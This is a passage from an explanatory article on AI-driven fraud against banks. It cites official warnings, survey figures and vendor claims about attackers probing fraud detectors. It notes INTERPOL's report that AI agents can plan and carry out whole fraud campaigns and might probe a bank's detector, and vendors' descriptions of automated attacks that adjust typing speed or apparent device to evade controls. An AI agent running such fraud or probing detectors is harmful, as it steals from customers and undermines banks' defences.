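The lack of public cases in banking is weak evidence that none have happened. Banks rarely publish details of fraud, and a computed evasion that worked would look like any other missed fraud in their records. But criminals have little need to compute evasions while simpler methods still work. Khaleej Times' *AI cyberattacks threaten global banking networks with unprecedented fraud* (2026) describes an Australian case from March 2023, in which 1,598 accounts at a business of Bendigo and Adelaide Bank shared the password "123456".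 Intruders got into about 257 of them and made transactions worth roughly A$490,000.

#### Warnings from 2025 and 2026

Recent official warnings mostly concern deception and break-ins. In December 2025, the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank singled out manipulation of payers as a growing type of fraud that needs new countermeasures. They put total payment fraud in the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, up from €3.5 billion in 2023, but still about 0.002% of the value of all payments.

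INTERPOL (2026) reported that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods, but that figure doesn't measure success at evading detection models. INTERPOL also reported that AI agents can plan and carry out whole fraud campaigns. Such an agent could in principle also probe a bank's detector.

In early December 2026, according to Khaleej Times, the European Systemic Risk Board warned that advanced AI was amplifying cyber threats, and Brazil's central bank said that AI was leaving institutions less time to fix security flaws. Singapore issued an alert after thefts of customer data from two financial firms. Such data could help thieves imitate customers, even if they never study a detector.

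Fraud specialists also mostly report deception. IT-Online's *AI fraud is outpacing banking defences* (2026) cites a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners in which 44% of respondents said social engineering with deepfakes had increased significantly over the past two years, and 38% said the same of consumer scams.

Companies that sell fraud protection make stronger claims about probing. In the Bizcommunity article, Maritz says automated attacks already test banks' controls, track which payments they flag, and adjust details such as typing speed or the apparent device. Nishan Maharaj, from the same company, tells IT-Online that organised groups systematically test banks' sign-up processes, branch staff and call centres and share what they learn. Neither names a bank or describes a specific attack on a detector.

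An employee of Feedzai, another fraud-detection company, writes in TechRadar's *Technology is reinventing fraud* that AI is "largely defeating the customer, not the bank's systems", and that direct attacks on banks are likely to come next. The article also says that some AI-driven attacks already map banks' controls. All three work for companies that profit from demand for better defences, but their accounts are plausible. The probing they describe resembles a closed-box attack with labels, and an AI agent could do it more cheaply than a person. The thief would still need a supply of cards or accounts to test.
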